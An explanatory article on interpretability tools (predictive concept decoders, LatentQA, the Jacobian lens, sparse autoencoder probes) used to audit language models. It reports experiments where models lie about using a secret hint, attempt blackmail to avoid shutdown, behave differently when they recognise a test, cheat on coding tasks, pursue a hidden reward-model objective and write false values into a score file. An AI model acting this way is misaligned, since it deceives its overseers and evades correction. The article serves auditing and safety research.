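The automatic labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels that people wrote, and cost about five cents per neuron. This is a clear advance on OpenAI's 2023 *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. But with an average of 0.61, many of the labels could still be bad.

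The scores are also a poor measure of how well the descriptions fit weaker activity. Of the 25 excerpts used to test each description, 20 are those where the neuron is most active, and the other five are random. A concept can be among a token's top 16 at a much lower strength than in those 20 excerpts, and its label may not fit there. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activity, which their descriptions might not cover.

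On this measure, the PCD's concepts did better than those of sparse autoencoders when both were trained on fewer than 36 million tokens of text. With more text, sparse autoencoders with 50 active concepts overtook the PCD, whose scores levelled off at around 100 million tokens. To find out why, Huang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to preserve the subject network's predictions instead of its activations. Their scores levelled off too, which points to training on prediction as the cause. The researchers suggest that prediction may be too easy a task for the encoder to keep improving. They used the PCD trained on 72 million tokens in the experiments described below.

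### Questions about the user

After pretraining, the researchers froze the encoder and finetuned the reader on questions about what the subject network assumes about its user. The data come from *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In each example, a system message reveals something about the user, such as that she is a mother of two, and the user then asks for advice that depends on it, such as what to wear to a wedding. If the subject network suggests a dress, its response shows that it assumes the user is a woman. Choi and colleagues kept only examples in which the assumption shown in the response matched the system message and was stronger than the subject network's default assumption, so the right answers reflect the network's behavior as well as the content of the system message.

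The reader gets concepts only from the user's message, so it has to rely on whatever information about the system message the subject network carried forward. Huang and colleagues trained the reader on 78 attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age.

They compared it with LatentQA, which gives the reader whole activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) builds its training data by putting an instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary question. Another language model writes questions and answers about how the subject network will behave, and the reader learns to give those answers from the activations. Some examples hide the instruction's activations from the reader, which could otherwise learn to copy the instruction's words.

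In one test, the subject network secretly played one of 25 scientists, and the reader had to identify which one from the network's activations. The reader was right 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which was given the whole conversation but no activations. With a list of more varied characters, the lead was only 2.7 points. The activations were most useful when the text fit several candidates, such as talk of codebreaking, which could have come from either Claude Shannon or Alan Turing.

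Huang and colleagues compared the PCD with a LatentQA reader trained on the same data. With little pretraining, the PCD was worse at inferring gender and age, but with 36 million or more tokens of pretraining it was about as accurate. A PCD did poorly when its encoder came from a sparse autoencoder and was not trained with the reader. On this task, then, the restriction to 16 concepts reduces accuracy only slightly if the encoder and reader are trained together.

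The concepts that help the reader can still be hard for a person to interpret. In one example with a male user, the paper lists two labels as relevant, the token "Jeff" in names of people or places and the name "Luis". The reader can treat both as signs that the user is male, but a person reading the labels might conclude that the conversation mentions people called Jeff and Luis.

Choi and colleagues also tried a LatentQA reader on real conversations. Its answers matched users' actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the subject network directly. They matched the network's revealed belief 73% of the time. Agreement with the network's belief matters more to a safety investigator, because a wrong assumption about the user can change the network's behaviour as much as a correct one.

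### What the restriction costs

Huang and colleagues then tested three situations in which a model may not report what is going on. They also ran the trained reader with the restriction switched off, so that it received whole activations. The effect depended on the task:

| Task | Effect of removing the restriction |
|---|---|
| User's gender and age | Accuracy falls |
| Most complicated set of jailbreaks | Score more than triples |
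| Secret hints | Score rises to the best of any method |
| Injected concepts | Little change |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it would normally refuse. The researchers applied three known attacks to 50 harmful requests and kept the prompts that worked. They gave the reader the concepts from the prompt, but not the response, and asked what the assistant was thinking about. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, judged each answer and counted it as "aware" only if it named the whole harmful action. The researchers also asked the subject network itself, both as a participant in the conversation and as an outside observer.

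On average, the PCD named the harmful action more often than either LatentQA or the subject network. With one attack, the reader restricted to 16 concepts did so half the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. With the most complicated attack, the score more than tripled when the same reader received whole activations, so the activations must have contained information that the 16 concepts often left out. In those cases, an auditor who relied on the concept list would have missed the problem. Raising the number of concepts to 32 helped, but raising it to 64 sometimes made the results worse, probably because the reader had only trained with 16.

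The unrestricted PCD also beat LatentQA, although the two have the same design and were trained on the same text. Huang and colleagues suggest that training with a short list forces the reader to pick up finer details. If so, the restriction can be useful during training even where it hurts performance at test time.

These scores are probably higher than an auditor would get in practice. The researchers tried three wordings of the question and reported the best one for each method and attack, but an auditor who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which wording is best. All the methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair. If the three wordings were equally good, with a true rate of 30%, picking the best would add only about two to six points by chance. The actual gain may be larger, because the researchers had found that the answers were sensitive to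 wording.

The test also included no harmless prompts, so it measures misses but not false alarms. A reader that named a crime whenever the prompt mentioned one would do well, even though it would falsely flag a crime novel.

In the hint test, the subject network had to give a prime number, such as the 9,950th, that it couldn't find unaided. The researchers added the answer to the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut" and told the model to pretend it had worked the number out. When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the model usually made up a clever calculation. The unrestricted PCD was best at revealing the hint and LatentQA was close behind, but neither has a concept list that people can audit. The version with 16 concepts began to work only after 72 million tokens of pretraining, and Huang and colleagues describe its performance as "nontrivial".

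The readers may only have recovered the prompt. Some of the PCD's answers repeated the phrase "top-secret shortcut" and the instruction to pretend, and one LatentQA answer included a six-digit prime. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) offers a way to check for this. One model reconstructs the input text from the activations, and another answers the question from the reconstruction alone. If the second model does as well as the reader, the reader's answers don't show that it extracted anything about the subject network beyond its input. A developer who already has the prompt would gain nothing from a reader that only recovers it. Huang and colleagues also don't report testing the reader on the same questions without a hint, so a reader that always answered "yes" would have had a perfect score.

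The test with injected concepts avoids this problem. The user's message is just "Hi.", so the prompt contains nothing about the concept. To inject the concept of trumpets, for example, the researchers subtract the activations for a similar passage about something else from those for a passage about trumpets. They add the difference to the activations of "Hi." and ask the reader whether the assistant is thinking of a specific concept. Across 58 concepts, the PCD named the right one much more often than LatentQA or the subject network did. With enough pretraining, the reader did as well with 16 concepts as with whole activations.

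The subject network is a weak baseline on this task. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that even a model about 50 times larger from the same family cannot notice injected concepts. The task also suits the PCD because the encoder is meant to find strong directions and an injected concept is a single strong direction, whereas a plan to deceive a user may not be one.

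Huang and colleagues also compared the PCD's dictionary with a sparse autoencoder's by examining the labels of the 16 directions closest to each injected concept. Both dictionaries reliably included at least one related label, but the sparse autoencoder's had more directly relevant ones. One of the PCD's labels for "denim" mentioned jeans, but one for "dog" described the characters "(s" in plural words, and one for "betrayal" was about the word "functionality". The researchers conclude that ordinary sparse autoencoders may still provide the best dictionary for studying activations. However, a sparse autoencoder's concepts had worked poorly for the reader in the test on user attributes, so the best vocabulary for the reader may differ from the best one for a human auditor.

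### Checking an answer against the list

The main argument for the concept list is that it lets an auditor check surprising answers. The reader receives only the active concepts from the subject network, so Huang and colleagues say that any prediction can be traced to a small set of concepts that people can inspect.

However, the reader is a copy of a chat model, so it can also answer from its existing knowledge of the usual reasons for refusing a request. If the list contains "explosives", it can produce a plausible reason why an assistant might refuse without finding that reason in the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a similar problem with related readers, which already had knowledge of the censored facts they were supposed to extract and gave answers more readily when they received no activations. An auditor can test for this by asking the same question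 with an empty concept list, or with the list from an unrelated prompt.

The refusal case shows how much such controls matter. Huang and colleagues gave the subject network 50 harmful requests, which it refused, usually citing the user's safety. When they asked the reader whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the reader mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the strongest active concepts had a label that began with "tokens like '.'", followed by "mentions of legal or formal contexts", responsibility and future events. The researchers treat this as independent evidence that the subject network represents legal concerns.

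But the label starts with the full stop, and the example request in the paper ends with one. The concept may have been active because of the punctuation. The obvious check is to see how often it is active on harmless requests. If that share is $q$, the concept is

$$\frac{48/50}{q} = \frac{0.96}{q}$$

times as common on the harmful requests as on the harmless ones. If $q$ is 5%, the ratio is about 19, and the concept clearly has something to do with harmful requests or refusals. If $q$ is 96%, the ratio is 1, and finding the concept active tells the auditor nothing about the refusal. The paper reports no harmless control, so the 48 cases can't support the claim about legal concerns.

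A good control would include harmless requests with and without a full stop, harmful requests without one, and harmless questions about the law. If the concept were active whenever there was a full stop, the legal interpretation would be wrong. If it were active on legal questions and harmful requests regardless of punctuation, that interpretation would be much more plausible.

The agreement between the answer and the label is also less independent than it seems. The labels come from a separate process, but the reader's answer depends on the same list that the auditor is checking. If the encoder misrepresents the activation, the list and the answer will both be wrong. The concept was active on nearly every request, but the reader mentioned liability only about half the time, so the concept's presence alone can't explain the answers. The auditor could remove the concept from the list and ask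 again. If the reader still mentioned liability, the answer did not depend on that concept.

Even a well-supported legal concept wouldn't show that legal worries caused the refusal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to test, and in their announcement of the system they call the results preliminary.

Their other case has better support. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which would make sense if the numbers were dates, since 11 September comes after 9 September. When the researchers asked the reader which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the reader's answers mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts with labels about dates were among the strongest in more than 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake, which is evidence from an intervention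 that dates matter.

That evidence came from the neurons, however, and the PCD's results only matched it afterwards. The paper doesn't report whether the date concepts are less active when the model compares decimals correctly. The reader mentioned dates in only about 30% of its answers, so an auditor who asked once would probably have missed the explanation, but the concept list would usually have pointed to it.

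### The case for end-to-end training

Researchers usually look for explanations by hand or with general-purpose language models that run experiments. Huang and colleagues argue that neither approach will keep up with larger networks. They propose training assistants directly on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as predicting a network's behaviour or finding the neurons that control it. Any text that the network processes can then become training data. They argue that an assistant that does such a task well must have learned something true about the network.

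This inference is stronger for some tasks than others. An assistant must have learned something about how the network works if it correctly predicts which neurons to switch off, but may have learned mostly about web pages if it predicts a page's next words. The PCD's pretraining is closer to the second task, although finetuning on revealed beliefs relates its training more closely to the network's behaviour.

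The researchers see the encoder as an assistant that learns to make activations understandable to whoever reads the list. They don't claim that the 16 directions are the network's true units of thought. Training with a human reader would produce concepts that people understand, but the PCD's reader is a language model, which the researchers call a very rough proxy for a human. The labels "Jeff" and "Luis" show the gap between the two. The paper doesn't test whether people reach better conclusions with the list than without it, which would be the most direct evidence that the list helps with auditing.

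Huang and colleagues also presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, but no other group appears to have published a replication by October 2026. Follow-up work has concentrated on readers without a concept list. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, cite the PCD but develop readers that take activations directly. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what such a reader can express, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in finetuned readers. The PCD can therefore miss a concept if the encoder leaves it off the list or if the reader fails to use it when it is listed.

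The list also doesn't show how its concepts relate to each other, and adding more concepts would not fix this. If "user", "assistant" and "deceive" are all active at a token, an auditor can't tell from the labels whether the assistant is deceiving the user or the reverse. Huang and colleagues suggest that future encoders could output relations between concepts and read several tokens and layers at once. An auditor could then look for a statement such as "the assistant is deceiving the user" instead of guessing it from three separate words.

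## Reading a language model's activations as a list of words

The PCD learns its concepts from data, and a separate method then has to name them. A summary written in the subject network's own tokens doesn't need this step, because each of its directions already corresponds to a word or part of a word.

The logit lens is the simplest summary of this kind. At the end of its last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which has one row per token. This gives every token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation $h$ from an earlier layer:

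$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h).$$

Here norm rescales the vector, as the model does before its last step. The top tokens are the ones to which the model would give the highest probabilities if the remaining layers added nothing to the vector.

But those layers do add something, and they also change the directions in which the model stores what it has already worked out. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, shows the effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. To complete "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider before it can work out that it has eight legs. At layer 15 and for several layers above it, the logit lens gives words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

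### Allowing for the later layers

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* derives it from the effect of a small change. Add a small vector $\delta$ to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at token $t$ and at every later token $t'$. For small $\delta$, the alteration is nearly linear:

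$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

The fraction is a Jacobian matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount by which entry $i$ of the final vector changes when entry $j$ of the earlier one goes up by a unit. The researchers average this matrix over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and over all pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$:

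$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The lens then works like the logit lens, with $J_\ell$ standing in for all the layers it skips:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big).$$

Softmax turns the scores into percentages without changing their order. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The average includes effects on later tokens, so a word can reach the top of the list long before the model writes it, or even if the model never writes it.

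A Jacobian from a single passage would mix the words that an activation generally disposes the model to say with the use that this passage makes of the activation. If the passage asks how many legs an animal has, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to write "eight". In a passage about gardening, the same change doesn't make "eight" more likely, but it still makes "spider" a little more likely. Averaging over many passages shrinks the effect on "eight" and preserves the effect on "spider". Gurnee and colleagues found that ten passages were enough for the J-lens to outperform competing methods, and that more data brought modest gains.

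On the Gemma prompt, Hugging Face found "spiders" at layer 21 with the J-lens. The word ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before it appeared at all with the logit lens.

An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a translation for each layer to match the model's final prediction. It tends to show the answer early and skip the intermediate steps. On a question whose answer is red, the colour of Mars, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens shows "red" from about two fifths of the way through the model. Across six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the J-lens recovered that step more often than either of the other two methods, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. An auditor can read the model's output directly, so recovering the unspoken step matters more than predicting the next token.

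### A case with three numbers

Suppose an activation has three entries, $h = (2, 1, 5)$, and the averaged Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

There are three tokens, with unembedding rows $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$. Multiplying $h$ by $J$ gives $Jh = (2, 0.5, 0)$. The tokens' scores are 2, 0.5 and −2, leaving out norm, which only rescales them, so the list has the tokens in that order.

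The third entry is the largest in the activation, yet it could be 5 or −500 and the list would be the same.

The third entry may still affect the model despite a zero in $J$. It might raise a token's score in half of all contexts and lower it by the same amount in the other half, so that the average is zero. Or it might matter only in a kind of passage that turns up once in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 passages has about a one-in-ten chance of including such a passage, which would get only a thousandth of the weight in the average. The rare case should worry a safety investigator, because a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger could depend on such a direction.

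Real lenses seldom contain an exact zero. In the middle layers, the token directions spread over most of the dimensions of the residual stream, so a complete list of scores would reveal a lot. But people read only the top 10 or 25 tokens, so they miss anything too weak or too diffuse to rank that high.

### How much of an activation the words cover

To measure coverage, Gurnee and colleagues rebuild each activation from token directions. The direction of token $i$ is $v_i$, the $i$-th row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so many combinations would fit. They therefore allow only a few directions, with no negative amounts:

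$$h \approx \sum_i c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_i \text{ nonzero}.$$

The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a combination can produce exactly, with $k$ usually no more than 25. In the three-number case, the first two directions are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0.5,0)$. Adding two of each gives the J-space part of the activation, $(2,1,0)$, and leaves a remainder of $(0,0,5)$. The J-space part has a squared length of 5, which is 17% of the activation's total of 30.

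In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model used for most of the experiments, the share is smaller. About 25 token directions are typically active at once, and they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Similarly, at most about 15% of a sparse autoencoder's features line up closely with a few token directions without simply driving the next word, and most of the rest seem to concern syntax and bookkeeping.

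The lists are readable only in part of the network. On a scale where the first layer is 0 and the last is 100, meaningful words appear from about 38 to about 92. Below that range the readouts are mostly noise, and above it they become predictions of the next token. To check whether the lower boundary was a quirk of the lens, the researchers looked for it without the lens by feeding the model a blend of two country names. The activation stayed between the two countries in early layers but settled on one of them from about 38 on the scale, which suggests that something in the model itself changes there. Earlier layers may still hold verbal content in a form the lens can't read.

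A small share of the variance can still have a large effect. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contains "spider". When the researchers swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions. In another test, the researchers split each unspoken concept into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases and swapping the remainder in 28%, although the remainder held most of the variance. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the J-space part fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

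Whether a swap works depends on the subject, however. When the researchers swapped one country for another, the model's answers changed to match in 42 of 48 trials, but when they swapped number words, the answers did so in none of 48. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions it uses for them don't match the tokens.

### What suppressing the words does

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the strongest words. At each token, they found the ten most active token directions, deleted the activation's component along each, and let the model continue. They kept any word that was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletions would disrupt its reasoning rather than its ability to say the answer.

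At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores for multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage barely changed. Performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing dropped well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing removed. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep track of the steps internally.

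The tasks that survive are as important for safety as those that fail, because they show what a model can do without any sign of it in the list. One experiment used passages with a fixed line width. To continue such a passage, the model has to track the number of characters in the line so that it can break the line in the right place. It did this well, but no numbers appeared in the word list, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where the line broke. When the researchers instead asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The pattern held across eleven passages.

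The model used the count in both cases, but the count appeared in the list only when the model had to report it or reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a harmful behaviour might also become automatic with enough practice, and the list would then miss it.

### Words that signal recognition of a test

Auditors of language models have the same worry as the buyer of the car on the test track, and the J-lens let them investigate it.

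In the test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. It reads that an executive is having an affair and will shut the assistant down that day. Some earlier Claude models tried blackmail in this situation. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". It also showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the news of the shutdown.

The researchers collected 28 tokens that pointed to recognition of a staged scene, including "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock". They deleted these directions at every token in the middle layers and ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the scenario:

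| | Normal | With test-recognition words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

So the model's good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, but not entirely, because it still refused and gave ethical reasons in most of the altered runs.

The experiment compares deletion only with no deletion, and also testing the deletion of 28 unrelated words would have made it stronger. Tokens such as "fake", "sham" and "fals" also relate to falsehood in general, so removing them may have affected more than test recognition. Another experiment in the paper has a better control. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented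 a software bug and now had to report its progress. On a scale where 1 is fully dishonest, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25, so the words clearly mattered to the behaviour that training had added.

The blackmail case also shows how easily one can misread a list. Just before the model's reply, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening", "assassination" and "murder". An auditor who took these words as a plan would have raised a false alarm, since the unaltered model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The words may describe the situation, an option the model went on to reject, or the kind of story it was reading. In 71% of the normal runs, an auditor could learn without the lens that the model recognized the test, because the model wrote that it was being tested.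 The lens added a way to remove that recognition and see what changed.

To measure test recognition on a larger scale, Gurnee and colleagues built a J-lens score from the words "fictional" and "simulation", measured against 100 unrelated words. They compared it with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text that a second model can use to rebuild the activation. In audits of Claude Opus 4.6, the autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as places where the model recognized a test without saying so. Given one flagged and one unflagged position, the J-lens score was higher for the flagged one about 85% of the time.

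This level of accuracy would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because flagged positions are so rare. A fairly typical cut-off would catch three quarters of them and wrongly pick out a fifth of the rest, returning roughly 150 flagged positions and nearly 19,000 others. The score is more convincing as an average. When researchers rewrote eleven sets of test prompts to look like real use, the average score fell in all eleven, and the fall was statistically significant in eight. Even so, only ten of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude.

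### Two models trained to misbehave

When investigators plant a behaviour in a model, they know what the list should show. One test model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It was trained first on invented documents that described ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it cheated and became broadly misaligned. Safety training then only partly fixed the problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a version from each stage and to a clean version. They made each reply begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" reached the list's top ten.

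The clean version showed almost none of these words, while the other three all showed many. One of the requests was to write code to check credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem in any version.

The meaning of the words is less clear. They were already common after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. They might reflect a readiness to deceive, or just recent training on a lot of text about deceptive code. A useful comparison would be a model trained on the same subject, but to catch cheating. If "fraud" and "trick" appeared there too, they would be weak evidence of bad intentions.

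The other model had a hidden objective. It learned in training that reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training, have odd preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe. It also learned to satisfy these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The researchers looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words read from its activations at the start of its replies. Both words appeared across all three kinds of prompt: recipes and other requests that could trigger the behavior, questions about the model itself, and neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. When the logit lens was used on the misaligned model, neither word appeared.

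This is strong evidence that the objective affected the model's activations, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would see "reward" and "bias" among "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have to work out that the first two were odd. Comparing the list with the clean version's makes that easy, but someone auditing a new model may not have a clean version.

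Readouts from ordinary models pose the same difficulty. During an audit before release, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that the lens revealed the model's intentions. That may be right, but "data manipulation" can also mean routine editing. Counting how often the word appears during honest edits would help settle which reading is correct.

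### From single tokens to phrases

Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as approximate and incomplete. It replaces many nonlinear layers with one matrix, and at some positions the top words make no sense. The researchers don't know whether those words are noise or content that people fail to recognise. Like the PCD's list, a J-lens readout leaves out how its concepts relate to each other. The researchers don't think monitoring the J-space is enough to catch every sophisticated plan.

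They did more to overcome the limited vocabulary than any other limit. "Blackmail" is not a single token, so the lens showed only "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appeared as two separate words.

Their template lens builds a direction for any word from examples. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would come. If $\mu_w$ is the subject network's average activation at the end of the passages for word $w$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, the direction is

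$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.

The template lens showed "blackmail" as a whole word. On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens did much worse when the unspoken concept was several tokens long, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of the unspoken concept, as the tuned lens does, and a few words rank near the top on many texts where they are irrelevant. Someone also has to choose the words in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

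To find phrases that aren't on a preset list, the researchers trained an "oracle lens" on Haiku 4.5. One model proposes phrases, another turns each phrase into a direction, and the first is rewarded according to how well the directions rebuild the activation. In the blackmail scenario, the lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him" at a harmless word in an email's sign-off. These phrases express a relation, which a list of single words can't. But the lens shares the main weakness of readers, which is that a fluent model can invent things. The researchers expect less invention than from a natural-language autoencoder, because the model that turns phrases into directions stays fixed while the other one learns. On average, the oracle lens's phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in activations, after a rescaling that makes this figure hard to compare with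 the J-space's 10%.

### How well the readouts hold up elsewhere

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an automated investigator could use the J-lens. The investigator read the top 25 words at one layer and judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. Another model scored the investigator's answers and evidence out of ten. The J-lens did about as well as a natural-language autoencoder on four transcripts. On the other two, the J-lens scored 4.5 and 6.0, while the autoencoder scored 10.0 and 9.9.

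In the second transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking alone at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the answer key, the model represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The investigator with the J-lens found no Russian words that early and answered that it had not. That answer could have been right, but the key came from the autoencoder's descriptions, so answers based on the J-lens lost points whenever the two tools disagreed.

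Anthropic also invited outside commentary from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). Their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mainly relates the J-space to theories of consciousness, which doesn't affect how accurate the word lists are. But they also suspected that a count of 25 active words greatly overstates the number of separate ideas, because several tokens can stand for one thing. Later experiments supported this suspicion. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

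With lists of related words, by contrast, the readout included words the model had not reached yet. After a few animals from a list of 80, nearly all 80 appeared. After just the word "shark", the readout included "whale" and "submarine". A word may therefore appear only because the model is processing something related. If "poison" appears, an auditor should consider related words before concluding that the model is representing poison itself.

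In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has published code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia runs it on open models, so other researchers can check the readouts. The experiments on blackmail and test recognition are harder to check because they used Claude models whose weights Anthropic keeps private. Outsiders can run the same experiments on open models, but they can't confirm the 13 blackmail attempts in 180 runs.

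## Testing whether a summary matches what the network does

A word list or a concept dictionary can be wrong about the subject network even if every word seems to fit. The easiest check is to replace the activation with the summary and see how well the network still works. A more demanding check is to change a value inside the network and compare the result with what the summary predicts. The strongest check is to use the summary to prove something about the network's behaviour.

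### Putting the summary in the activation's place

One measure of how well a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat a$ matches the activation $a$ is the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert a - \bar a\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation and the sums run over many tokens. Another is to feed $\hat a$ to the later layers and measure how much worse the network gets at predicting text. The experiment with GPT-4's reconstructed activations used this second measure.

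Both measures are averages, so both can hide a small but important omission. Suppose a network represents "this is a test" along a direction that carries 0.1% of the variance. A summary that drops this direction can still explain 99.9% of the variance. If the direction matters for only one token in 10,000, and dropping it raises the prediction loss there by 5, the average loss rises by 0.0005.

The unexplained remainder, called the error vector, is partly predictable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. They also found that larger autoencoders mostly have high error on the same passages as smaller ones. An auditor who uses a larger autoencoder may therefore still get poor summaries of the same texts.

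Training data also affects the remainder. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares autoencoders trained for a single domain with GemmaScope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. The single-domain autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity tested, so it makes sense to measure reconstruction on the kind of text the safety question is about.

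Even a good reconstruction may use the wrong concepts. In two dimensions, any two directions that don't lie on the same line can rebuild every vector exactly, so perfect reconstruction doesn't show which two the network uses. Training for sparsity is supposed to narrow the choice, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

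### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Some researchers prefer to test a dictionary on a practical task because reconstruction scores are hard to interpret. The Alignment Forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that without measurable improvement on something useful, it isn't clear whether the field is making progress.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a safety-relevant task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They used activations from the 9-billion-parameter chat model Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests, some with jailbreaks added, and harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

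The researchers scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in the training data and about 0.999 on new jailbreaks. A detector that used only one entry from the autoencoder's dictionary did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. A detector with about 20 entries fit the training data and handled similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Finetuning the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

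To test whether the autoencoder had discarded relevant information, Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the reconstructions $\hat a$. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it lost 0.0018 on prompts similar to the training ones and 0.048 on the new ones. The loss was more than 25 times as large on the new prompts, which would worry an auditor most, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed it.

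The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse detectors are a poor test of whether a dictionary is complete. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, he argued, a detector restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that the size of the gap still suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts. He added that this was only one of several disappointing results that had made him pessimistic. Marks's objection is weaker against the probe on reconstructions, which could use everything the autoencoder preserved.

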